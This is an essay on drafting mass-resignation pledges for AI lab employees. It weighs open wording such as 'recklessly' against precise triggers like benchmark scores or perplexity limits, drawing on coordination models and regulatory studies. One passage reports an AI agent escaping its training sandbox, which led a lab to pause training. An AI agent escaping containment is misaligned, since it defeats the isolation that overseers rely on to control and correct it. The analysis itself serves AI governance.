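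The clause apparently ended two months later. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, but the license is now non-exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison took it to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. As of December 2026, there is no sign that the companies have restored it.

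Two companies that began with an open definition ended up with calendar dates. OpenAI gave certainty and predictability among its reasons, but the definition doesn't explain the whole change. The companies also renegotiated exclusivity and capped the payments, and they probably had several commercial motives.

A pledge can't rely on dates in the same way, because a date doesn't show what a lab has done. The pledge could use a panel, whose members would face the same questions as the signatories but could at least give them a single answer.

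### Why signatories need the same answer

Because a pledge depends on people resigning together, a signatory who is certain that the trigger has fired also has to think that enough of her colleagues have reached the same conclusion, and that they think she has too.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analyzed the same problem between citizens and rulers. A ruler cannot survive if enough citizens resist together, but a group that resists alone suffers for it and achieves nothing. Citizens can therefore stop a ruler from overstepping only if they agree on what counts as overstepping. They often disagree because their interests and values differ. The ruler can make this worse by mistreating one group and sharing the gains with another, which then has little reason to object.

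One of Weingast's cases is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had put up with the Crown's attacks on their rivals, the Whigs, until King James II turned on the Tories as well. After the two parties removed him, they listed the acts that were off limits to the Crown. Later kings had reason to respect the list, because a king who broke it could expect both parties to react.

Hadfield and Weingast's *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* extends the argument to any group that enforces its own rules by withdrawing cooperation or damaging a wrongdoer's reputation. Its members need a shared scheme for deciding what deserves punishment, and an institution that can say what the scheme contains. In the paper's model, this works only if the institution has certain features, including clarity and stability. Employees who resign en masse are withdrawing cooperation, and a pledge's text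 is an attempt at a shared scheme. If the text is open-worded and no court or panel interprets it, each signatory has to work out alone what counts as a violation.

Managers could also divide signatories, much as Weingast's ruler divides citizens. Suppose a planned release alarms the safety researchers, and the lab responds by giving them more computing power and inviting outside testers. The safety researchers might sincerely decide that the release is no longer reckless, while engineers who had promised to resign with them still think it is. If the trigger were a test score, those concessions would not affect whether it had fired.

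### Sixty out of a hundred

Suppose 100 people sign a pledge, and it works only if at least 60 of them resign. After a release, each signatory decides independently whether the trigger has fired, and each has the same probability p of deciding that it has. Everyone who decides that it has then resigns. The chance that the pledge works is the binomial probability of 60 or more:

P = sum from k = 60 to 100 of C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

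Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 100.

| Chance that each signatory thinks the trigger fired | Chance that at least 60 do |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% |
| 55% | 18% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 70% | 99% |

At 55 percent, the average is 55 resignations, five fewer than the pledge needs. The number typically varies by about five in either direction, so it reaches 60 only about 18 percent of the time. At 70 percent, the average is 70, and the number almost never falls below 60. A 15-point difference in individual opinion is therefore enough to change the pledge from one that will probably fail to one that will almost certainly succeed.

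Drafters should therefore care about fairly small changes in how people read the trigger. In some cases, open wording brings people closer to agreement. But if self-interest makes each signatory a little more reluctant to call a release reckless, and p falls from 70 percent to 60, the pledge's chance of working falls from 99 percent to 54. A bias that all 100 people share does not cancel out the way errors in different directions tend to.

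### Shared evidence and doubts about colleagues

Real signatories' decisions would be correlated, because they read the same documents and talk to each other. Suppose a damning internal memo has an even chance of leaking after the release. Each signatory has an 80 percent chance of deciding that the trigger fired if the memo leaks, and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. The average is still 55 percent, but the pledge now works about half the time instead of 18 percent of the time, because at least 60 people will almost certainly resign if the memo leaks, and fewer than 60 if it doesn't.

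Shared evidence can also make the pledge less likely to work. Suppose each signatory's chance of being persuaded averages 70 percent, but is 90 percent with the memo and 50 percent without it. The pledge then works only about 51 percent of the time, down from 99 percent when signatories judge independently. Independent judgments keep the group's result close to the average, whereas people who rely on the same evidence tend to be persuaded or unpersuaded together. If all 100 always reach the same verdict, the pledge's chance of working is p, so 55 percent or 70 percent.

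Signatories who look up a published test score know that their colleagues will find the same number. This matters because signatories act partly on what they believe about each other.

Suppose each signatory has a 70 percent chance of thinking that the trigger fired, but believes the figure for everyone else is only 55 percent. A signatory who is certain that it fired needs at least 59 of the other 99 to agree, and would put the chance of that at about 21 percent. Few people would give up a job at those odds, so nobody might resign, even though there was a 99 percent chance that at least 60 signatories would think the trigger had fired.

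Milder doubts also make the pledge less likely to work. If one in ten of the people who think the trigger fired stays for fear of resigning alone, the share who act falls from 70 percent to 63, and the pledge's chance of working falls from 99 percent to 77. If one in five stays, that chance falls to 24 percent.

Lab employees may well misjudge each other in this way. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears them express fear in private. Anyone relying on public statements would underestimate how worried these colleagues are. Hubinger's and Marks's posts probably corrected that underestimate a little, at least for the two of them.

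Organizers can reduce the fear of resigning alone by collecting resignations in confidence and delivering them only if at least 60 arrive. That would not help if signatories disagree about whether the trigger has fired. If each of 100 signatories independently had a 55 percent chance of deciding that it had, the organizers would collect 60 resignations only 18 percent of the time.

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

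The calculation assumes something about how people would behave. In two experiments, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people behaved when they had to pay to avoid a shared loss without knowing exactly where the danger began. The research was about climate negotiations, although the first group of players did not know that.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, every member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Each student's fair share of the 150 was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, knowing that neither was binding.

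When the groups knew the threshold, 18 out of 20 avoided the loss. Knowing the exact size of the loss, rather than only that it would be between €10 and €20, made no significant difference. When they knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Average purchases fell from just over 150 chips to just under 80, even though these students had proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more. With a known threshold, 98 percent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while more than three-quarters bought fewer when the threshold was unknown.

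*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then looked at how much uncertainty it takes to cause this collapse. The answer can be predicted from the prices. Suppose the group will reach the top of the possible range if you buy your full share. Buying one chip fewer saves you €1 but loses you its €0.05 return, a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, it also raises your chance of losing €15 by 1/w, which is an expected loss of €15/w. You therefore gain on average by buying one chip fewer if 15/w is less than 0.95, or if the range is wider than about 15.8 chips.

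The experiment had five versions, with ten groups in each:

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The collapse came where the theory predicted, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. With the 10-chip range, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance. With the 20-chip range, every group suffered it. (The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so the new evidence is probably in the middle three.)

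The game is only loosely comparable to a pledge. The students were playing for a few euros, and they didn't know how many chips the group needed, whereas signatories wouldn't know whether their colleagues considered a release reckless. The students' task was easier in one respect, because they all knew the same range and a computerized spinning wheel set the threshold at the end.

If the pattern does carry over, small improvements to an open trigger may not be enough. When the range of uncertainty narrowed from 100 chips to 20, more students kept their pledges, but no more groups avoided the loss. Adding a paragraph to explain "reckless" might likewise bring signatories closer to agreement and still leave too few of them willing to resign.

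## What can open wording do that precise wording cannot?

Signatories are likely to disagree about what a word like "recklessly" means, but defenders of such open wording can make four claims for it. It covers events that nobody foresaw. A lab that can't tell where the line is will stay well back from it. When employees walk out, open wording gives a moral reason that outsiders understand. And people who would never agree on a test score as the red line can all sign it. Most of the evidence comes from nursing homes, accounting departments and courts, each of which has something that a pledge lacks.

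### Events nobody foresaw

California bans "unfair" business practices without listing them. In 1962, criminal defendants argued that the law was too vague to be constitutional. The court upheld it, because no legislature could list in advance practices that "may run the gamut of human ingenuity and chicanery". Raban (2010) uses the case in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty* to argue that precise rules cannot capture some subjects at all.

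Suppose signatories have adopted the 80 percent rule, and the lab has not released anything, but it lets a model run its own safety tests and discard the ones it fails. The rule does not cover this because the drafters never thought of it, but a standard such as "acts recklessly" plausibly would.

Open wording can also remain suitable when circumstances change. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a manufacturer that leaves out an expensive safety device. That may be reasonable one year and negligent the next, once the device is cheap. A requirement to install any device that is worth its cost works in both years, but lawmakers would have to rewrite a rule that allowed the omission.

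The claim that open wording can cover unforeseen events is close to true by definition, since a standard doesn't tie the trigger to particular facts. But this coverage helps only if signatories agree that the new event counts, and they would be applying the standard to something they had never discussed.

### Nursing-home inspectors

People can apply broad wording more consistently than one might expect. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad requirements for nursing homes, including a homelike environment and respect for residents' dignity. Critics called them "motherhood statements", and Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit in *The Politics of Legalism* that they had agreed and had doubted that inspectors could rate such things reliably. American inspectors, by contrast, had more than 500 federal requirements to check by 1986, and most had over a thousand once state rules were included.

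To test the Australian system, the researchers sent an experienced nurse into each of 50 homes alongside the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team first rated every requirement as met, needing action or needing urgent action, without discussing their findings. The reliability of their total scores was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 percent of homes, and in 94 percent after comparing notes. On 12 of the 31 requirements, fewer than half of the homes passed, so the agreement was not just a result of most homes passing everything.

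Inspectors agreed much less often in American double inspections. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and agreed on only 8 percent of the 437 deficiencies they cited. In Tennessee, the second team came a day after the first and cited only 25 percent of the regulations that the first had cited. The highest agreement was 58 percent, in a study of New York and Massachusetts in which both teams inspected the home at the same time.

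These figures exaggerate the difference. The American percentages count only faults, while the Australian ones also count agreement that a home had met a requirement. If two American teams both passed a home on 480 rules, that agreement would not be counted. The 58 percent also came from the study whose timing was most like that of the Australian one. But the researchers, who had watched 103 inspections in the two countries, thought the gap was too wide for differences in method to explain.

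They blamed the number of American rules. Nobody can keep a thousand requirements in mind, and one inspector said colleagues used about 10 percent of them repeatedly and most never. Inspectors often decided something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite, so the result depended on how hard they searched. Australian teams could go through all 31 requirements, list the evidence for and against each, and explain their ratings to the home's managers.

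A pledge with one precise trigger does not have this problem, so the study is better evidence against long lists than against numbers. In Wisconsin, pairs of nursing-home professionals reached a reliability of 0.78 using a simple measure with 11 criteria, which also suggests that length caused much of the problem.

The Australian inspectors had training and regular practice, and did not lose their jobs for giving a home a bad rating. Even so, Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors in different states would disagree. Signatories at several labs might disagree too. They could at least copy the Australian teams' habit of writing down the evidence and discussing it together. About half of the Australian disagreements arose because the raters had collected different information, and shared notes can fix that.

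### Predictable for whom?

Raban thinks people who make the usual case for precise rules confuse two kinds of predictability. A lawyer who knows the facts can easily predict how a court will apply a precise rule. The people who live under the rule want to predict what will happen to them, but often know nothing about the rule until they are in trouble.

A Michigan statute, for example, let people recover insurance benefits only for losses in the year before they sued. One insurer corresponded with a customer for two years before denying his claim. When he sued, the court applied the statute as written, so he lost the benefits for losses more than a year old, even though he had no reason to sue until the denial. The statute was clear, but few policyholders would have expected this result.

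Someone who signed the 80 percent rule to prevent a biological attack may also be surprised to have to resign over a release to vetted hospitals. A pledge against "reckless" releases would be closer to what that person thought they were signing. Raban thinks vague standards are often more predictable than rules because they repeat norms people already live by. Korobkin similarly suggests that a company may find it cheaper to do what others in its business do than to learn a complicated rule.

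AI labs have few settled norms for people to rely on, though. If signatories judged their lab by what other labs do, they would have to excuse any risk that all the labs took.

Signatories deciding whether to resign are also in much the same position as Raban's lawyers, because they need to predict how several hundred other people will apply a text to a set of facts. Raban concedes that precise rules are by definition better for making such predictions. He argues from selected cases rather than data, and accepts that vague standards depend on good faith and a skilled legal profession. The drafters of a pledge can hope that signatories will act in good faith, but they have no judges to apply its wording.

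### Keeping a lab away from the line

Accounting offers the closest test of whether vague wording makes people cautious. A company that leases an aircraft may have to record the lease as a debt, which makes its finances look worse. The old American rules required this if the lease covered 75 percent or more of the aircraft's useful life. The international rules used the phrase "the major part" of its life instead of a percentage.

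*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers applied more or less precise requirements. Under the less precise wording, the officers reported less aggressively and agreed with each other more. There was evidence that they worried about regulators second-guessing them. An officer who stops at 74 percent when the threshold is 75 can point to the rule, but one who relies on "the major part" has to defend a judgment.

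In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues repeated part of this work with 135 experienced finance professionals in the United States and Bangladesh. Each played the controller of a company that was just short of its profit forecast and could reach it by keeping a lease off the balance sheet. Some read that the managers could sell their stock at any time, and others that the managers could not sell it for at least five years. Participants rated their decision from 1 to 10, where 10 meant they would definitely record the lease as a debt.

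When managers could sell their stock at once, the looser wording again led to more cautious reporting. But when the stock was locked up, the average rating under the looser wording fell from 6.9 to 5.1, and the 75 percent rule became the stricter of the two. Lab executives whose equity takes years to vest may be more like the managers with locked-up stock.

Participants who had worked with the phrase "the major part" said, on average, that it meant at least 63 percent, well below 75. Defenders of standards hope for this extra caution. However, only 26 of the 67 people in this group put the figure between 70 and 80 percent. That spread matters little to a controller who decides alone, but it matters to signatories because they need to agree.

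With a pledge, the lab is in the financial officer's position, and the signatories have to second-guess it as an auditor would. In an experiment reported in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type* (Jamal and Tan, 2010), financial managers dealt with an auditor who cared about principles, cared about rules, or wanted to please the client. Under loose wording, managers were least likely to hide the lease when the auditor cared about principles, but the type of auditor made no difference under precise wording. Signatories depend on the lab for their pay, so some may behave more like the auditor who wants to please the client.

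Agoglia and colleagues found nearly the reverse for a company's own audit committee. A strong committee restrained officers under the precise requirement but made no difference under the loose one. The two experiments varied different things, since a committee can be strong without caring about principles, so it remains unclear how much the quality of oversight matters for open wording.

Results from real companies are mixed as well. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins, 2012) compared companies under the American and international requirements. Ten of the 32 companies following the American requirements recorded none of their leases as debt, compared with four of the 32 following the international ones. But *The standard-setters' toolkit* (Henderson and O'Brien, 2017) studied retail and transportation companies in Australia,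 Canada, the UK and the US, and found that removing the numerical thresholds made no material difference to how companies reported leases.

Another experiment is relevant to signatories, who may be looking for a reason to stay. Hunter and colleagues describe work by Peytcheva (2018), who paid people for classifying a picture of an animal as a rabbit rather than a duck. When the picture was clear, it made no difference whether the instructions used general principles or specific rules. When it was ambiguous, fewer people chose the paid answer under general principles. This is some evidence against the worry that vague wording always invites self-serving answers, although a small payment is a much weaker temptation than a career.

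### Can an unclear threat deter?

An uncertain threat can still deter a lab if the punishment is large, although a lab may ignore staff whose actions it can't predict. Suppose a walkout would cost a lab $1 billion, and skipping a month of safety testing would earn it $50 million. On average, the lab would lose money by skipping the tests if the chance of a walkout were above 5 percent.

Take the earlier example in which 100 people sign and 60 must resign for the pledge to work. Under a standard, the lab's expected loss depends on how likely each signatory is to call the release reckless:

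| Chance that each signatory calls it reckless | Chance of a walkout | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | $30 million |
| 55% | 18% | $180 million |
| 60% | 54% | $540 million |

A lab that was sure of the 50 percent figure would skip the tests. If it thought all three figures equally likely, the average chance of a walkout would be 25 percent and the expected loss $250 million, so it would run the tests. Under the 80 percent rule, a lab whose model scored 79 would not expect a walkout. Uncertainty can therefore deter a lab that a precise rule would not, even when no one is confident that the staff would act.

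This works only if the lab thinks its staff might be close to walking out. If each signatory had a 45 percent chance of calling the release reckless, the chance of a walkout would be well under 1 percent. Managers can also reduce their uncertainty by asking staff what they think before a release, which a driver can't do with a jury.

For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organizations about nursing-home regulation and compared their answers with their compliance. Executives who expected inspectors to detect violations complied somewhat better, but the expected likelihood and severity of punishment made no measurable difference. Regulators had few punishments available, so the result may not extend to the threat of a mass resignation. If it does, drafters should focus less on making the threat frightening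 and more on whether managers expect staff to notice a breach.

### When the lab knows more than its staff

The lab will usually know more than the signatories about what its safeguards cost and how well they work. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models how a better-informed party can exploit a standard. In the model, a regulator wants banks to hold more capital, but only if it doesn't cost them too much, and only each bank knows its own cost. With a standard, the regulator asks for "due care", watches what the banks do, and only then decides how much was enough.

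A regulator that waits can learn what the banks know from the choices they make. With many small banks and cheap corrections, a standard can do better than a rule, especially when the regulator starts out very unsure of the costs. But a single large bank moves first and knows that its choice will influence the requirement.

Suppose a safeguard would prevent harm worth 75. It costs a lab 10 to build before a release, but if the lab has to withdraw the model and add it later, that costs another 70. Demanding the safeguard in advance produces a net benefit of 65. Demanding it afterwards costs 80 to prevent 75 of harm, so a regulator who weighs costs against benefits would let it go. In general, late enforcement is worthwhile only if

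benefit > cost of the safeguard + cost of the late correction

A lab that expects the regulator to reason this way can skip the safeguard it would have built if the regulator had announced a rule beforehand.

A lab facing its own staff is more like the single bank than the many small ones. Signatories can't order a correction, but after a release they would probably ask whether resigning could still do any good. If anyone can already download the model, the lab cannot withdraw it, and the word "recklessly" leaves signatories more room than a precise pledge would to talk themselves out of leaving. However, Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator always enforces an announced rule, whereas signatories might break even a precise pledge.

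The lab can also exploit a rule by withholding information. If the trigger is a test score and the lab keeps the score secret, signatories may never learn that they should have resigned. If the trigger were a standard such as recklessness, they could treat the secrecy itself as reckless.

Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* describes an accounting model by Pingyang Gao, Haresh Sapra and Hao Xue in which principles work best when the evidence is strong enough, while rules are better when it is weak because they prevent managers from manipulating the outcome. For a pledge, this suggests using open wording for conduct that staff can see for themselves. The model is less helpful when the lab controls the evidence, since a rule is then only as reliable as the score the lab reports.

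### A reason outsiders understand

A legislator or a relative can understand "We resigned because the company recklessly released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon." If employees instead say "We resigned because the model scored 81 percent on test Y," they have to explain test Y, and their reason may sound like a technicality. Coxon's complaint about companies not "acting responsibly" needed no such explanation.

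Moral words are also easier for a company to contest than a published score. Braithwaite and Braithwaite quote the legal scholar Mark Kelman, who thought that standards rest on a hope of reaching moral consensus. Without that consensus, one person's idea of justice can look like "a rhetorical cover for a self-serving program". A lab could make a similar accusation against employees who call it reckless and then join a competitor.

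There is little evidence for this claim, since none of the nursing-home or accounting studies measured how the public reacts to a protest. Open wording probably has a real but small advantage here, because signatories who use a precise trigger can still explain their moral reasons when they leave.

### Signatures from people who disagree

Open wording might help a statement gain more support. *Pacing the Frontier*, an employee statement from July 2026, drew more than a thousand signatures with a general request for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories did not have to agree on how fast development should go, what would justify slowing it, or who would decide.

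The signatories' comments suggest that they wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that companies must coordinate to slow down. Christian Ryan of Anthropic saw a US-backed effort as vital to the liberties of the free world. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. Wording that the head of a lab is happy to sign can attract many signatures, but a pledge also has to restrain the people who run the lab.

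The February letter supporting Anthropic was narrower. It backed limits on two uses of AI, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous warfare, and asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. It had just over 200 signatures when Axios reported on it. Its wording was still fairly open, since people could disagree about how much human involvement stops a weapon from being "fully" autonomous. But someone who worried about AI and didn't object to military work could sign the July statement and not this one.

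Wording alone does not explain the difference. The 200 was an early count from two companies, while people from several more signed in July. The February signers were also opposing the government during a live dispute, whereas the July signers were asking for its help. Neither document called for anyone to resign, so they provide very little evidence of how many people would sign a pledge that might mean losing their jobs.

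If open wording attracted more signatories to a pledge, the extra signatories could partly make up for disagreement about whether the trigger has fired. Suppose 300 people sign instead of 100, and the pledge still needs 60 resignations. If each signatory independently has a 25 percent chance of deciding that the trigger has fired, about 75 would resign, and the chance of reaching 60 is 98 percent. That chance falls to about 50 percent if each has a 20 percent chance of deciding so, and to about 1 percent if each has a 15 percent chance.

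A pledge can therefore work even if most signatories think its trigger has not been met. But in the 25 percent case, about 225 people who made the same promise would still work at the lab, and the lab could point out that three-quarters of its critics thought it had done nothing reckless.

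## Where does precise wording miss its target?

A precise trigger names a measurable sign of the danger, such as a test score, rather than the danger itself. The two usually occur together, but a model can have one without the other, and an employer that knows the sign can try to avoid it without reducing the danger.

### When nobody is trying to cheat

A model can get a high score on a virology exam because the questions were in its training data, and still be useless to someone in a laboratory. If the red line is releasing a model that scores above 80 percent, a lab that releases this one crosses the line without creating the danger it was meant to prevent.

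Lawmakers have had the opposite problem with computing power, where a precise threshold can miss capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 training operations as a threshold for frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than that to train, often much less. Better algorithms let Anthropic train stronger models with less computation. The company doesn't seem to have been dodging the laws, since it has been asking for a threshold ten times lower since June.

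Even a good test can mislead signatories if dangerous releases are rare. Suppose that 2 of a lab's next 100 releases are dangerous, and that the trigger fires on 90 percent of dangerous releases and 5 percent of harmless ones. These figures are invented, but few real tests are likely to do much better. The expected number of firings is

dangerous: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
harmless: 98 × 0.05 = 4.9

Only about 27 percent of the releases that set off the trigger (1.8 out of 6.7) would therefore be dangerous. Signatories can resign only once, so they would probably do so over a harmless release. For most of the releases that set off the trigger to be dangerous, fewer than 1.8 percent of harmless releases could set it off. Drafters can achieve this by raising the threshold, but they would then miss more of the dangerous releases.

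### An employer that looks for exceptions

The case for a common resignation agreement came with a warning that, if enough staff signed, a company that didn't care about safety would do best to search the red lines for caveats that let it keep improving its AI without technically crossing one. AI researchers call this behavior specification gaming when a model satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose.

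Signing a pledge gives a lab a strong reason to care whether a model scores 79 or 81 on test Y, when it had little reason to care before. Drafters will have based the threshold on older models, whose developers were not trying to stay below it. If a trigger used to catch 90 percent of dangerous models and the lab learns to keep half of those below the threshold, the trigger will catch only 45 percent. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people have a reason to manipulate it.

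The political scientist Dan Altman finds that states exploit each other's red lines when the lines are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. In the Berlin blockade of 1948, the Soviet Union exploited an incomplete line by closing the roads, railways and canals into the western half of the city without attacking anyone. The Western powers would have had to use force to reopen them and were not prepared to start a war over it, so they flew in supplies instead. To stop the flights, the Soviets would have had to shoot down aircraft, and they were not prepared to start a war either.

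A pledge can have all four weaknesses. For example, a pledge triggered by the release of a model with a certain test score is incomplete if the lab can do the same harm without a release. It is imprecise if nobody knows whether giving ten customers access counts as a release, and hard to verify if only the lab knows the score.

Precise wording helps least when a red line is arbitrary. If the line is a test score of 80 percent, a lab might release a model that scores 81 and bet that nobody will give up a career over one point, since nothing changes in a model between those scores. If nobody resigns, the lab can try 83. A threshold at a natural break, such as letting the public download a model for the first time, is harder to cross gradually. States can answer a small encroachment with a small response and keep larger ones in reserve, but signatories who have promised only to resign have no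 smaller response.

### "Deploys", "model" and "scores"

One possible trigger is "The company deploys a model that scores above 80 percent on test Y." A lab's lawyers would probably look for loopholes first in the words around the number, even though the number makes the trigger look precise.

A pledge that uses the word "deploys" may not cover a model that only the company's own staff use. In November 2026, Anthropic's most capable model in internal use scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, while its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. If "deploys" means "sells to customers", the pledge would apply to the weaker model but not the stronger one, which the company could be using to build its successor.

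The wording "lets anyone use, including its own staff" would trigger the pledge when the safety team began testing the model. Naming the use is probably better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that labs keep new frontier models out of AI research for a set number of days after training. A pledge could similarly cover a lab that "uses the model for AI research" before some other condition is met.

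A model can also be dangerous before anyone uses it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from its training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Under almost any definition, a lab has not deployed an agent that is still in training, so a red line that covers only deployment would miss this escape.

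A red line that refers only to a "model" can miss the multi-part systems that customers usually use. Suppose the red line is a score of 80 percent, and a model scores 72 percent alone, 79 percent with a search tool, and 86 percent when a second model checks its answers. The lab can truthfully say that none of its models has scored above 80. Adding "or any system that includes the model" would cover the 86 percent result, but it would also make the lab answerable for tools that outside customers attach later. Drafters might limit the wording to systems that the lab itself offers or uses. They also need to decide whether a score for one version counts for the next. Otherwise, the lab could test one version and release a slightly different one.

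The word "scores" in a pledge leaves open who runs the test, how many attempts the model gets, and whether its safeguards are on. These choices can easily change the result by a few points. Anthropic's comparison put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, three points behind Fable 5.2, but Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public. If a pledge set its threshold at 178, whether people had to resign could depend on the configuration tested.

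An outside tester helps only if it can publish what it finds. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. If a trigger had been tied to one of the redacted measurements, nobody without access to that measurement could have used it. A trigger tied to METR's published conclusions would still have been usable, although those conclusions are judgments.

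Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Until such evaluators can report scores, drafters could still use a rule, but word it so that a lab also crosses the red line by keeping its score secret: "The company releases a model without publishing an outside evaluator's score on test Y, or with a score above 80 percent."

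### The case for perplexity

The most detailed recent argument about where to put a precise line concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026) that labs should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and backed perplexity as a yardstick.

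To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. They average the logarithms of those probabilities and reverse the sign, which gives the loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N
perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right continuation a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. At 25 percent, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. A lower number therefore means a better model, and a limit would forbid labs to go below it. OpenAI published a figure of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its latest models are below 0.8, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. (These are losses, since perplexity itself cannot fall below 1.)

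The yardstick has several advantages. It summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number, including some that nobody has thought to test for. It has also stayed informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Lorica (2026) concedes this point in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, despite opposing a single limit. Labs can measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so they would know they had reached a limit before they began reinforcement learning. That later stage uses rewards to teach a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

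That early warning would be valuable for a pledge, because signatories can still prevent a release if they act after pretraining but may be too late if they wait for a published exam score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits.

OpenAI's leaders did not propose a first limit, or say who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Pachocki also asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so critics of a perplexity-only limit are criticizing a narrower proposal than the original.

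### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called the measure an excellent research tool but thought it had three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

Loss after pretraining misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

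| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If labs had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to show the least a model can do, not the most. A trigger based on loss would therefore mainly be under-inclusive, because it would miss some highly capable models.

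Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much improvement would get past such a limit, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its perplexity before post-training. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

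If the result carries over to the leading labs, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't sure it would, especially once a cap gave labs a reason to put all their effort into other methods. A limit that halves the pace could still be worthwhile as a policy, but it would do less for signatories who wanted to stop a particular dangerous model, because the lab could reach the same ability another way.

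Kaplan's second drawback is that labs could make the number look worse while losing almost nothing. They could change how training winds down, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model has learned. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a lab that wanted a lower score on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the score, and auditors would be more likely to notice.

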